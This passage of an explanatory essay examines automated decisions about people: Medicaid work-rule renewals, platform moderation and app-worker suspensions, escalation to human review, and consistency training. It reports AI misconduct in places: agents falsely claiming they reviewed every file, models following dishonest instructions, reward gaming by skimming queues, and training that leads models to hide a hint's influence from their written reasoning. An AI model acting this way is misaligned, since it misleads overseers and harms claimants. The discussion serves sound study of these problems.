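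The experiments have serious problems. Gina Perry, who studied the archives, found that the experimenter often pressed participants well beyond the script, and that many of them had doubted the shocks were real. In a 2020 analysis, Perry and colleagues found that participants who believed the other man was in pain were more likely to stop. Distance may have affected belief, since it is easier to suspect a trick when the victim is behind a wall. With only 40 people in each condition, chance could explain the smaller gaps, but it is very unlikely to explain the one between 65% and 30%.

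Milgram's results are also hard to apply to an office because his design can't separate two effects of closeness. When participants were closer to the man they believed they were shocking, they felt more personally involved, but they also learned more about what they were doing to him. If the information made the difference, an agency could get some of the benefit of closeness by showing designers real files and the consequences of past errors.

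Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how AI can distance people from their own dishonesty. In the basic task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they gave a machine explicit rules for what to report, about 75% were. Others set only a goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, which let them benefit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. Between 12% and 16% of them were honest.

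In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and language models carried out fully dishonest ones much more often than human agents did. Warnings against cheating reduced this but did not reliably stop every model. A ban on the specific form of cheating worked better than a general appeal to ethics.

The dice games had no claimants, and the sums were small. The scale also offered profit as an explicit choice, which a benefits agency's software would not. But managers do set goals of this kind. An official who would never write "refuse people who are entitled" might tell an agent to "minimise improper payments", and the agent could pursue that by refusing every doubtful case. An agency can prevent this by naming both improper payment and wrongful refusal as errors in the instructions, with wrongful refusal first if that is the one it most wants to avoid. Explicit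 rules are not enough by themselves, because Robodebt's averaging was an explicit rule and still produced wrong debts.

### The full file or a summary

Fox used one-paragraph descriptions partly because they were already in a spreadsheet. Giving a language model a short input instead of a full file saves little money. If a full Medicaid file takes 4,000 tokens and a summary takes 400, reading the full files for 36 million checks a year would take 129.6 billion more tokens. At a dollar per million tokens, that is about $130,000 a year, or roughly a third of a cent per check. If a model writes the summary, it has to read the full file first, so the agency saves money only if it uses the summary several times.

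If a summary leaves out the doctor's page, neither the model that decides the case nor a tester who works from the same summaries can detect the omission. Someone should take a sample of original files, mark the fact in each that matters most to the outcome, and count how often that fact appears in what the model receives. If it is missing in 30 of 1,000 files, up to 30 people could get an unfair decision because of the summaries, however good the model is.

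Giving a model more of a person's file does not always help. Irrelevant text can distract it, and some parts of the file, such as an earlier verdict or a neighbour's anonymous complaint, may do harm. The agency should have someone judge each kind of document and decide whether to leave it out, rather than let a length limit cut off whatever comes last. It should also publish the list of what it excludes.

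### A criterion with two sides

Medicaid's phrase "medically frail" is almost as open to interpretation as "DEI" until someone defines it. A prompt for the woman's renewal could state the legal test, explain what "significantly impairs" means for a person whose condition comes and goes, and give one example of someone who qualifies and one of someone who doesn't. By approving those examples, lawyers would openly make the kind of decisions that Bovens and Zouridis saw designers make unnoticed.

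The direction of the question matters as much as the definition. If the model is asked "Does anything in this file suggest that she can work?", the answer is yes, because she worked 31 hours last month. If it is asked "Does anything suggest that she can't?", the answer is also yes, because of the doctor's page. A designer who asks only one of these questions has largely settled the case. The legal question is which way the evidence as a whole points. A tester can check the wording by also asking the model the reverse question. If the same file produces "exempt" in one run and "not exempt" in the other, the result depends on the wording.

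### Room for "cannot tell"

If a model can only answer "exempt" or "not exempt", it has to decide even when evidence is missing, and it will usually treat a missing page as if the person had no illness. Adding a third answer, "cannot tell", solves this only if the agency also decides what happens next. The woman's cover could continue while someone asks her doctor for a clearer copy. If the software instead closes her case after ten days without a reply, the refusal is only delayed, and the missing evidence still counts against her, much as it did against people whose averages stood because they couldn't find their payslips.

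A tester can replace the doctor's page with a note that one page failed to scan. The model should then answer "cannot tell" and name the missing page. It should rarely give that answer for complete, clear files. If it does so for a third of them, it is avoiding decisions, and the people in those files will wait for no reason.

### A reason tied to the file

The model should first quote the passage it relies on, then name the part of the legal test the passage bears on, and give its verdict last. That order lets the evidence influence the verdict, which Fox's prompt prevented. Ordinary software can check that the quoted words appear in the file and reject the answer if they don't.

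An accurate quotation can still be irrelevant to the test. ChatGPT's explanations often repeated the grant descriptions faithfully. The Roman law project would have contributed to understanding Roman law, but that had nothing to do with the criterion. A reviewer can see this kind of gap more easily if the model names the part of the test that each quotation bears on. For the woman, the passage about waking unable to move her legs two or three mornings a week belongs under "significantly impairs", and the rare diagnosis belongs under "serious or complex". If the model refuses her and cites only the 31 hours, she and her doctor can see at once what it failed to address.

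### Letting the model object to the task

Fox's format left ChatGPT no space to point out that nobody had defined DEI, or that a heating system seemed an odd thing to ask about. A designer can add a separate field where the model reports problems with its instructions, such as an undefined term, a rule that conflicts with the law it has been given, or a required document that is missing from the file.

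A concern that the model enters in this field should not change the verdict on the file, since a person's result shouldn't depend on whether the model happened to raise one. The field is useful for finding patterns across many files. One complaint in a million files may be noise, but if the model reports in 4% of files that the rules don't say how to treat intermittent illness, the designers have overlooked a situation that affects 40,000 people in a million. An official has to judge these objections, because models also raise mistaken ones. The model should state its concern openly and then either do the task or decline it, since an agency would be worse off with a model that quietly did the work badly.

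Someone also has to be required to answer objections. McDonald knew the grants, objected in writing before the cancellations went out, and was right about many of them. The two men who received his objection were free to ignore it. A model's objection will be just as easy to ignore if it goes only to the person who wrote the prompt.

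## Choosing which cases get more thought or a person

When a model answers "cannot tell", someone has to take over the case. Some cases with a definite answer also need a second look. An agency can't spend an hour on every file, so it has to choose which cases to escalate, meaning send to a slower process, a stronger model or a person.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule is to escalate a case when

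p × H > c

Here p is the chance that the verdict is wrong, H is the harm a wrong verdict would do, and c is the cost of the review. Harm and cost have to be in the same unit, which usually means putting a rough price on the harm.

Suppose a platform's model deletes a post as an insult, and there is a 10% chance that the post was a joke. If wrongly deleting a joke does $5 of harm, the expected harm is 50 cents. Two minutes of review by a moderator paid $30 an hour costs $1, so the post doesn't justify a person's time. Now suppose the model suspends the account a courier relies on for income, with a 3% chance of a mistake. If a wrongful suspension would cost the courier $4,000 in earnings, the expected harm is $120, which justifies twenty minutes of review at a cost of $10.

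A review is worthwhile when the chance of error is greater than c divided by H, which is 20% for the joke and 0.25% for the account. The platform would have to be more than 99.75% sure that a suspension was correct before it could skip the review, so in practice a person should look at nearly all suspensions.

H has to be the harm to the person affected. A delivery platform loses very little when it suspends one courier, because another courier takes the orders. If the platform used its own loss as H, it would review almost no suspensions.

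A stronger model lowers c. If it can reread a case for five cents, the joke qualifies for a second reading whenever the first verdict has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. The second model shouldn't see that verdict, since models tend to give scores closer to ones they've already seen.

The rule also assumes that reviewers are always right. Suppose the system gets 30 of 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers correct 60% of its errors but wrongly reverse 2% of its correct verdicts. If they reviewed all 1,000 cases, they would fix 18 and spoil about 19. Sending reviewers many cases that the system already handles well can therefore do more harm than good.

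Reviewing even a small share of cases takes a lot of work. If an agency escalates 5% of a million cases and each takes ten minutes, its staff need about 8,300 hours, or between four and five people working full time for a year. For 36 million Medicaid checks a year, the same share would take 300,000 hours and about 170 people. At $30 an hour, that is $9 million, or 25 cents per check. A state could reasonably pay that, but only if the 5% includes most of the cases that need a person.

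### Finding the cases that need it

Asking the model how sure it is may give a poor estimate of p, because the stated confidence is itself generated text, and nothing guarantees that a model is right nine times in ten when it writes "90%". Models can also be confident of verdicts that change with the other files in the batch. An agency could check stated confidence against known answers and correct it, but the correction would only hold on average. Even if a model is right in 95% of the cases where it reports 95%, it might be right on 99% of the payroll files in that group and only 60% of the unusual medical files.

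Disagreement between repeated runs is more informative. Suppose the model would exempt the woman with periodic paralysis in 70% of runs, and a file goes to a person whenever three runs disagree. All three would agree only 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), so her file has a 63% chance of going to a person. For a claimant the model would exempt in 95% of runs, the chance is about 14%. Reading a 4,000-token file three times costs just over a cent at a dollar per million tokens. The runs need some variation, such as a different order of documents or a reworded question, because a model that always picks the most likely token will mostly repeat itself.

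Repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If the scanning software drops the doctor's page, all three runs will refuse the woman. The agency therefore needs some flags that don't depend on the model's verdict.

One kind of flag marks severity, which raises H. Ordinary software can pick out claimants who would lose dialysis or a regular prescription, or accounts that receive weekly payments. Severity can also depend on timing. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. A correction the next morning would have been little use to the organisers. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that they couldn't get back into the account for several hours after the suspension.

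Rare facts are another reason to escalate, because a system's average accuracy barely reflects how it handles them. The most common form of periodic paralysis affects roughly one person in 100,000, which would be about 180 of the 18 million people facing Medicaid's work rules. A model could misjudge all of them without any visible change in its accuracy. Software can flag a diagnosis that appears in very few files, or a handwritten attachment when most files have none.

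A person's objection is often the best signal that a case needs review, since they know facts that the file may lack. But objecting takes time, a notice they can understand and some confidence in dealing with officials, and people who are ill or have just lost an account may have none of these. An objection should always be enough to get a review, but an agency that reviews only the cases people object to will miss many of the people it has wronged.

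### How the platforms divided the work

Social media companies have made these choices at the largest scale. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people will still write the policies, test the models and make "the most complex, high‑impact decisions", including the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account. By June, Wallace reports, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

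That division of labour is close to what the escalation rule recommends, but users describe a different process. In *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reports that people who lost Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. Both descriptions may be accurate if a person makes the final decision but many appeals never reach that stage.

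Meta says its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. But employees told the *Guardian* that the systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that wrongly affected users now find it harder to get help (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be true, because errors can fall overall while rising in some languages. Each error also does more harm if it takes longer to correct.

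Meta and TikTok have fewer people to correct automated moderation decisions than before. Meta's moderators for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 by August, according to Drecksler (2026). Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 6,354 in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report for the first half of 2026, when it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in late 2025 were "confirmed as correct". If that rate held for the later automated removals, about 2.3 million of them would not be confirmed as correct.

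Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write that better models could remove legitimate speech less often, give users clearer explanations and spare reviewers from horrific material. They also warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They want Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight, whether people or machines do the moderating. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that the Board would for the first time examine how Meta disables accounts.

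Some users get a human review much sooner than others. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, a court ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally. Meta told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. The promise makes sense, because a restriction in the last weeks of a campaign does a great deal of harm. A restriction would also do serious harm to a shopkeeper who takes all her orders through Instagram, but she has no court acting on her behalf.

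### What an overturn rate can show

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions, first with the platform and then before an independent dispute body, whose decisions aren't binding. In the act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they had fully or partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rates varied enormously:

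| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The 39% figure doesn't measure the error rate across all moderation decisions, because people who did nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal. Meta estimates in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one in ten of its post removals is a mistake.

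Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 10% of them wrongly. If users appeal 6% of the wrong removals and 1% of the correct ones, the platform receives 6,000 justified appeals and 9,000 unjustified ones. With perfect reviewers, the overturn rate is 40%. A second platform gets only 2% of its million removals wrong, but its appeal form is easier, so users appeal 30% of the wrong removals. That also makes 6,000 justified appeals, and if there are 9,000 unjustified ones, the overturn rate is again 40%. The first platform leaves 94,000 mistakes uncorrected and the second leaves 14,000.

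A low overturn rate is also inconclusive. YouTube's 9.6% could mean that its first decisions are good or that its reviews of appeals are superficial. YouTube also accounted for about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms imposed on users for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which may also discourage people with good complaints. If the same model makes the decision and reviews the appeal, the overturn rate can fall simply because the model gives the same answer twice. To estimate the true error rate, the platform has to review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

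Overturn rates are more useful for spotting a problem with one particular rule or item. In a 2022 decision, the Oversight Board considered a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man. Meta had mistakenly added it to a bank of forbidden images, and software then removed every matching copy. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% succeeded, yet the image stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. One copy of a cartoon may not justify a moderator's time under the escalation rule, but the harm from a faulty entry in the bank adds up across every copy removed. Someone should have reviewed the entry after the first few successful appeals.

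The figures from the independent bodies need even more care. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes submitted to them in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Of the disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. He wonders whether stronger cases are more likely to reach that stage or platforms are too lenient when they review their own decisions. The *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, suggests a simpler explanation. The centre made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, and 72% were default decisions, which it makes in the user's favour when the platform doesn't send the disputed content. Where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

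Users with suspended accounts fared worst. The centre received more than 14,000 requests to review a suspension, of which more than 5,000 were within its remit. It got the content it needed to make a real decision in fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those suspensions, but that figure is a weak basis for any estimate because the platforms determined which cases the centre could see. Most of the other users won by default, but a default decision doesn't oblige the platform to restore anything, and many of them wrote to the centre in frustration.

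### Drivers who lost their accounts

People who drive or deliver through an app lose their job when their account is suspended. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases brought by drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. In one, Uber had told drivers it was closing their accounts for fraud. The drivers lost a significant part of their income, according to WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three of the four messages Uber sent them gave no details of what the driver had allegedly done, and that Uber called its decisions final.

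Uber argued that the decisions were not fully automated because its staff had been involved. The court wasn't persuaded that their involvement was more than symbolic, and treated the closing of accounts over suspected fraud as automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR. In the Ola case, according to WageIndicator, the drivers asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", among other things. The court also held that companies can't cite trade secrets to withhold information a driver needs to understand such a decision. Uber didn't fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

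The rulings matter because the court asked what Uber's staff had actually done. A fraud score can also be wrong in ways that only the driver can explain. For example, two phones in one car may look suspicious, but a reviewer who never speaks to the driver can't learn that his brother borrows the car at weekends.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is more explicit. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, give those staff the training and authority to override an automated decision, and protect them from punishment for doing so. Workers can demand an explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. But the directive doesn't set a minimum for how much of the file the person deciding must read, so a platform might try to comply by having someone quickly click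 to approve each decision.

Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write these rules into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before (*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026), and the fourth appears to be Lithuania (Haász, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). The German government had not published a draft by late September (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026).

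About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. An EU directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until national law implements it. A courier in Berlin who loses their account this month must therefore still rely mainly on the GDPR and existing German law.

### The queue at the reviewer's desk

One could object that escalation only moves the problem. If the machine decides 950,000 easy cases and sends the other 50,000 to people, those people also have to decide in bulk, with the shortcuts that brings. Worse, each file already includes the machine's verdict, which could influence theirs.

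Experiments show that such a verdict can be very hard to resist, even for trained people who can see the evidence themselves. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the 40 suggestions in the main set were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

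Deference like this changes the escalation rule. If reviewers correct only a share r of the system's errors, a review is worth its cost when

p × H × r > c

With an r of 0.2, reviewing the courier's account is still worth $24 and costs $10, but many other reviews that looked worthwhile no longer are. Ben Green (2022), who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He worries that the requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts the blame to front-line staff.

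Reviewers don't always follow a tool's recommendation, however. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made a risk tool display some wrong scores. The call workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information about the allegation and the family.

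This is another reason to show reviewers the evidence before the recommendation, and they should also record their own verdict before seeing the system's. That takes longer than approving a recommendation, so the budget has to include the extra time from the start. To tell whether reviewers are reading the cases, it helps to check whether they agree with the system in cases where it turned out to be wrong. Their overall agreement rate isn't enough, because if the system is right in 90% of the escalated cases, a careful reviewer will agree with it about 90% of the time and someone who approves everything will agree 100% of the time, and the two can be hard to tell apart on a busy day.

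The agency also has to decide what happens when there are too few reviewers. Suppose the 50,000 escalated cases need 8,300 hours of review and the staff have 4,150. It is usually better to rank the cases by expected harm prevented per minute of review, give the top ones the full ten minutes or more, and let the rest wait. Cutting every review to five minutes would leave no time to ring a doctor.

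Waiting is acceptable only if it doesn't hurt the person. A benefits agency can keep someone's cover in place until a reviewer gets to the file, and a delivery platform can leave an account open unless it poses a specific danger to customers. The agency then pays for its own backlog, which gives it a reason to hire more reviewers or stop escalating files that don't need it. But the delay costs the agency nothing if the woman with periodic paralysis loses her cover on the first day and waits ten weeks for someone to read her doctor's page.

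## Training a model to give each case the same consideration

Separate prompts, fresh contexts and human reviewers all work around a model's faults. A developer, or an agency that runs an open model on its own computers, can also train the model further to reduce those faults. Training matters most for faults that remain when the model judges a single complete file, such as a verdict that depends on how vividly a doctor writes.

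### Penalising a difference that shouldn't matter

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to two versions of a prompt that differ only in something irrelevant. To make batched verdicts match single ones, a developer could train the model to minimise

L = L_task + λ × D(p_alone ‖ p_batch)

The task loss, L_task, measures how far the batched answer is from a known right answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities in the batch differ from those it gives when it reads the file alone. The weight λ sets how much that difference counts. The developer records the single-file probabilities before training and holds them fixed. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the single-file verdicts as changeable as the batched ones.

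Suppose the model approves a claim with probability 0.8 alone and 0.6 in a batch. Then

D = 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.4) ≈ 0.09

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the two probabilities matched, D would be zero.

The penalty depends on probabilities, but the claimant receives only a verdict. A model that always gives its likelier answer approves this claim both times. If the probability fell from 0.52 to 0.48 instead, the verdict would change, yet D would be only about 0.003. Training can therefore greatly reduce the penalty by correcting large shifts in probability that didn't change any verdicts. The developer should count changed verdicts before and after training rather than rely on the loss.

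Researchers have mostly tested consistency training on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user who is wrong. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had a model answer multiple-choice questions, then trained it to give the same answers when a user suggested a wrong option. Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggested option 67.8% of the time before training and 79.5% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved less, from 86.0% to 89.2%. Accuracy on questions without a suggestion changed by only about a percentage point in either model.

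The training answers have to come from the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, its accuracy on plain questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. An agency that switches to a new model should therefore use that model to generate new training answers, even if it has many old ones.

### When the single verdict is wrong

Consistency training assumes that the model already does well on the plain version of the prompt. Suppose it wrongly refuses the woman with periodic paralysis when it reads her file alone, with a probability of 0.8, and an expert has labelled the file "exempt". The two parts of the loss now pull in opposite directions. If the task loss is the usual one, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, they balance when the batched probability of refusal is

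0.8λ / (1 + λ)

With λ at 1, the result is 0.4, and she gets her exemption. With λ at 2, it is 0.53, and she is refused, because the model has learned to repeat the mistake it made on her file alone when it judges the file alongside others. A file without an expert label has no task loss, so training only teaches the model to copy the verdict it gave when it judged that file alone.

This is a risk because single verdicts aren't especially reliable. Xie and Alanwar adjusted the cut-offs so that batches and single prompts produced the same number of positive decisions, then compared each with the majority verdict from thirteen batches. Single verdicts differed from the majority on 10.4% of items, and verdicts from one further batch differed on 11.0%. In one combination of model and task, where the single verdict differed from the majority of fifteen batches, the human label matched the majority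 in 83% of cases.

Training only on files where several single runs agree would leave out many of the close cases, which are the most likely to change in a batch. Paying experts to label a few thousand close files is slower but probably a better use of the money.

Training can also strengthen a fault that the model shows consistently. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models one of four faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training, in 602 runs. Models exploited loopholes in a task less often after training in 63% of the relevant runs. Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples became less common in 72%, and sycophancy in only 25%. One method, which matches the model's internal activations instead of its words, reduced how often models exploited loopholes by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy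 by 19.

Irpan and colleagues had reduced sycophancy with the same method. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to their starting models, which were already sycophantic on the plain prompts and so learned to copy sycophantic answers. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 models, the increase in sycophancy averaged 19.8 points in base versions and disappeared in versions already trained to follow instructions. An agency would normally start with an instruction-trained model, which is reassuring, at least about sycophancy.

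A fourth fault is closer to the renewal case. Africa and Mani taught models a false shortcut, such as linking the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review to a particular range of ratings. Consistency training reduced reliance on the shortcut in half the runs, no better than chance. If a benefits model has learned that a normal examination means a person is fit for work, it will probably apply that rule whether it reads her file alone or in a batch, and training it to be more consistent won't remove the rule.

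### Matching verdicts but not explanations

The standard method trains the model to reproduce a whole answer, including its reasoning. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found a serious side effect. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to ignore one kind of misleading hint in exam questions. When a hint still changed an answer, the models mentioned the hint much less often than before training.

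A reviewer in a benefits office might notice that a previous case had influenced a verdict because the model wrote that a claimant was "less ill than the previous one". After this kind of training, the model might still make the comparison without writing it down.

Imran and colleagues' alternative matches only how often the model reaches a given verdict. Let p be the share of batched runs that exempt the claimant and q the share of single-file runs that do. Each batched run earns a reward of

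−(p − q) × (T − p)

where T is 1 if that run exempts her and 0 if it refuses. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.8, an exemption earns 0.08 and a refusal earns −0.12, so training makes exemptions more common. When the shares match, both earn nothing. The explanation never enters the reward.

Rate matching reduced the average influence of kinds of hint that the models had not trained on. It did so in both models, while the standard method clearly did so only in Llama. The models still mentioned the hints about as often as before, except that GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the training hint less often. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for the standard method, but each question took 128 runs with the hint and 128 without, for a total of 16,384 answers. The method therefore suits an agency with few suitable files and plenty of computing time.

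### Training against the effect of order

The closest published work to high-volume decisions comes from document search. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, trained models that score up to 20 documents in one prompt, after which software keeps every document above a cut-off. Their loss has two parts:

L = average of (s₁ − y)² + λ × average of (sᵢ − s̄)²

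Here y is the target score for a document, s₁ is the model's score in one order, sᵢ is its score in each order, and s̄ is the average of those scores. If a document scores 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in another, each score is 0.1 from the average of 0.7, and the second part is 0.01 before weighting. The targets came from the same model before training, so the method needs neither a stronger model nor human labels.

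The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. Ranking quality and overlap come from searches in 18 collections. The last column comes from a separate task, in which another model used the five highest-scoring passages to answer questions.

| Training | Ranking quality (0 to 1) | Overlap of kept documents between orders | Final answers changed by order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.370 | 0.439 | 22.1% |
| One order | 0.449 | 0.656 | 17.7% |
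| Shuffled orders | 0.455 | 0.760 | 16.2% |
| Shuffled orders with the penalty | 0.459 | 0.835 | 12.5% |

The three trained versions rank documents almost equally well but make quite different decisions. Overlap is the number of documents kept in both orders divided by the number kept in either. If each order kept 100 documents, an overlap of 0.656 would mean that 79 were kept in both, and 0.835 would mean that 91 were. Without training, averaging the scores from ten orders gave an overlap of only 0.707 and took ten times as much computation to run.

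The penalty also reduced instability when some of the candidate documents changed, even though the models had not been trained for such changes. The main model took about 90 hours of GPU time to train and then needed only one run per prompt.

Nine documents in a hundred would still drop out when the order changed. That would be far too many if the documents were people, especially since giving each one a separate prompt removes any effect of order. In Frohmann and colleagues' comparison, a model trained to score one document at a time ranked search results about as well (0.466). Shared prompts did help with questions whose answers depended on several passages together.

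A single claimant's file is more like that second task. It may hold payroll records, hospital letters and a scanned page, and the model needs all of them at once. The verdict should not depend on whether the doctor's page comes first or last, and order-consistency training on shuffled files could make it less sensitive to that order. Frohmann and colleagues included two legal collections with lawyers' judgments of relevance, but they did not test decisions about people.

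Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used rewards for a similar purpose in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. Their models answered each multiple-choice question with the options in five different orders. An answer scored 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, apart from small adjustments for length and format. It also gained λ if it matched the most common choice across the orders, and lost λ if it didn't. On seven benchmarks, the trained models were much less sensitive to the order of the options, and their accuracy stayed high.

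The weight λ needs an upper limit here too. Ignoring the small adjustments, a wrong answer that matches the majority earns λ − 1, and a right answer that differs from it earns 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the model earns more by joining a mistaken majority than by giving the right answer.

### Keeping the model responsive

A model that gives every case the same score has no inconsistency to penalise. When Frohmann and colleagues left out the first part of their loss, the model's scores became consistent but stopped reflecting relevance. A milder version of this failure would be harder to notice. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant text may learn to ignore too much, so a benefits model could start treating any unusual attachment as irrelevant.

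A developer could counter this by adding pairs of files in which a relevant fact does change. For two versions of the woman's file, one with an attack once a year and one with attacks two or three mornings a week, the extra penalty might be

max(0, m − (p_frequent − p_rare))

where the two probabilities are of exemption and m is the smallest acceptable gap. If m is 0.5 and the model exempts her with probability 0.6 in the frequent version and 0.3 in the rare one, the penalty is 0.2. Once the gap reaches 0.5, it disappears. People who know the legal test would have to set m, and set it separately for different facts. None of these studies tried such a penalty together with consistency training on benefit claims.

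### Rewarding the whole queue

Reinforcement learning can also score an agent on everything it does in a queue, which would expose faults that no single case shows, such as leaving files unopened. But an ordinary average can hide errors that affect the few people with the most to lose. Suppose a wrong verdict would deprive 5 of 1,000 claimants of a treatment they can't safely go without. If each correct verdict earns one point, an agent that gets all five wrong and everyone else right scores 99.5%. If the reward also deducts for computing costs, the agent could earn more by skimming every file and getting those five wrong.

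Counting each severe case as 50 points makes the five worth 250 of 1,245 points, or about 20%, so an agent that ignores them now loses a substantial part of its score. But the weight also changes which mistakes the agent tends to make. Suppose wrongly refusing a severe case loses the agent 50 points and wrongly exempting an ineligible person loses it one. An agent choosing between those two errors then does best by exempting anyone with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being a severe case. That may be right for dialysis, but it is a policy decision, so the agency should base the weight on its estimates of harm, the same ones it uses for escalation, rather than choose whatever number makes training work.

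Putting heavy weights on a few cases also makes the score vary more by chance. If each queue has five severe cases, an agent that judges such cases correctly 80% of the time would get all five right in about a third of queues and at least two wrong in about a quarter. The developer would need many training queues to distinguish a better agent from a lucky one. Each training queue could include more severe cases, but the agent might then overestimate how common they are in real queues.

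Developers can also reward the agent for its accuracy on whichever group it serves worst. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained text and image classifiers this way and raised accuracy on the worst-served group by 10 to 40 percentage points. The method worked only with strong measures against memorising the training data, because a model that has memorised every example scores equally well on all groups in training. Memorisation would be a severe problem with a small set of rare-disease cases.

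The agent must not decide which cases are severe, because it could earn more reward by calling difficult ones mild. Nor should developers rely on the agent to report whether it read a file, given how often agents claimed complete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' tests. Developers can check program logs instead. They can also place the same file near the start and end of a training queue and deduct points if the verdicts differ, as long as accuracy counts for enough that the agent can't score well by refusing everyone.

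No published study seems to have trained an agent this way on queues of people's cases. Even a well-designed total score would let good work on one case make up for neglect of another, so each severe case should also have to meet a minimum standard, however many easy cases the agent handles well.

### What developers write down

AI companies also train models on written principles. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists ways in which Claude's position differs from a human professional's. One is the number of people Claude deals with. Another is that every copy of a model has the same weights, so the copies' choices are highly correlated and a consistent mistake multiplies. Creel and Hellman had the same concern about one system making decisions everywhere.

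Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. This makes sense when a stranger asks a question that could be innocent or dangerous. A benefits model already has the claimant's file, so the relevant group is people with the same documented facts. If the model considered everyone who worked 31 hours and had a normal examination, it would overlook the page that sets the woman apart. A good way to check its verdict would be to consider everyone with well-documented attacks two or three mornings a week.

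Anthropic distinguishes the people on whose behalf Claude acts, such as operators and users, from others whose interests its work affects. Claude should still show the second group consideration and care, but several of the protections that operators can't remove concern users. A claimant whose file an agency puts in a prompt may never interact with the model, so an operator can't assume that a developer's rules for conversations will cover her.

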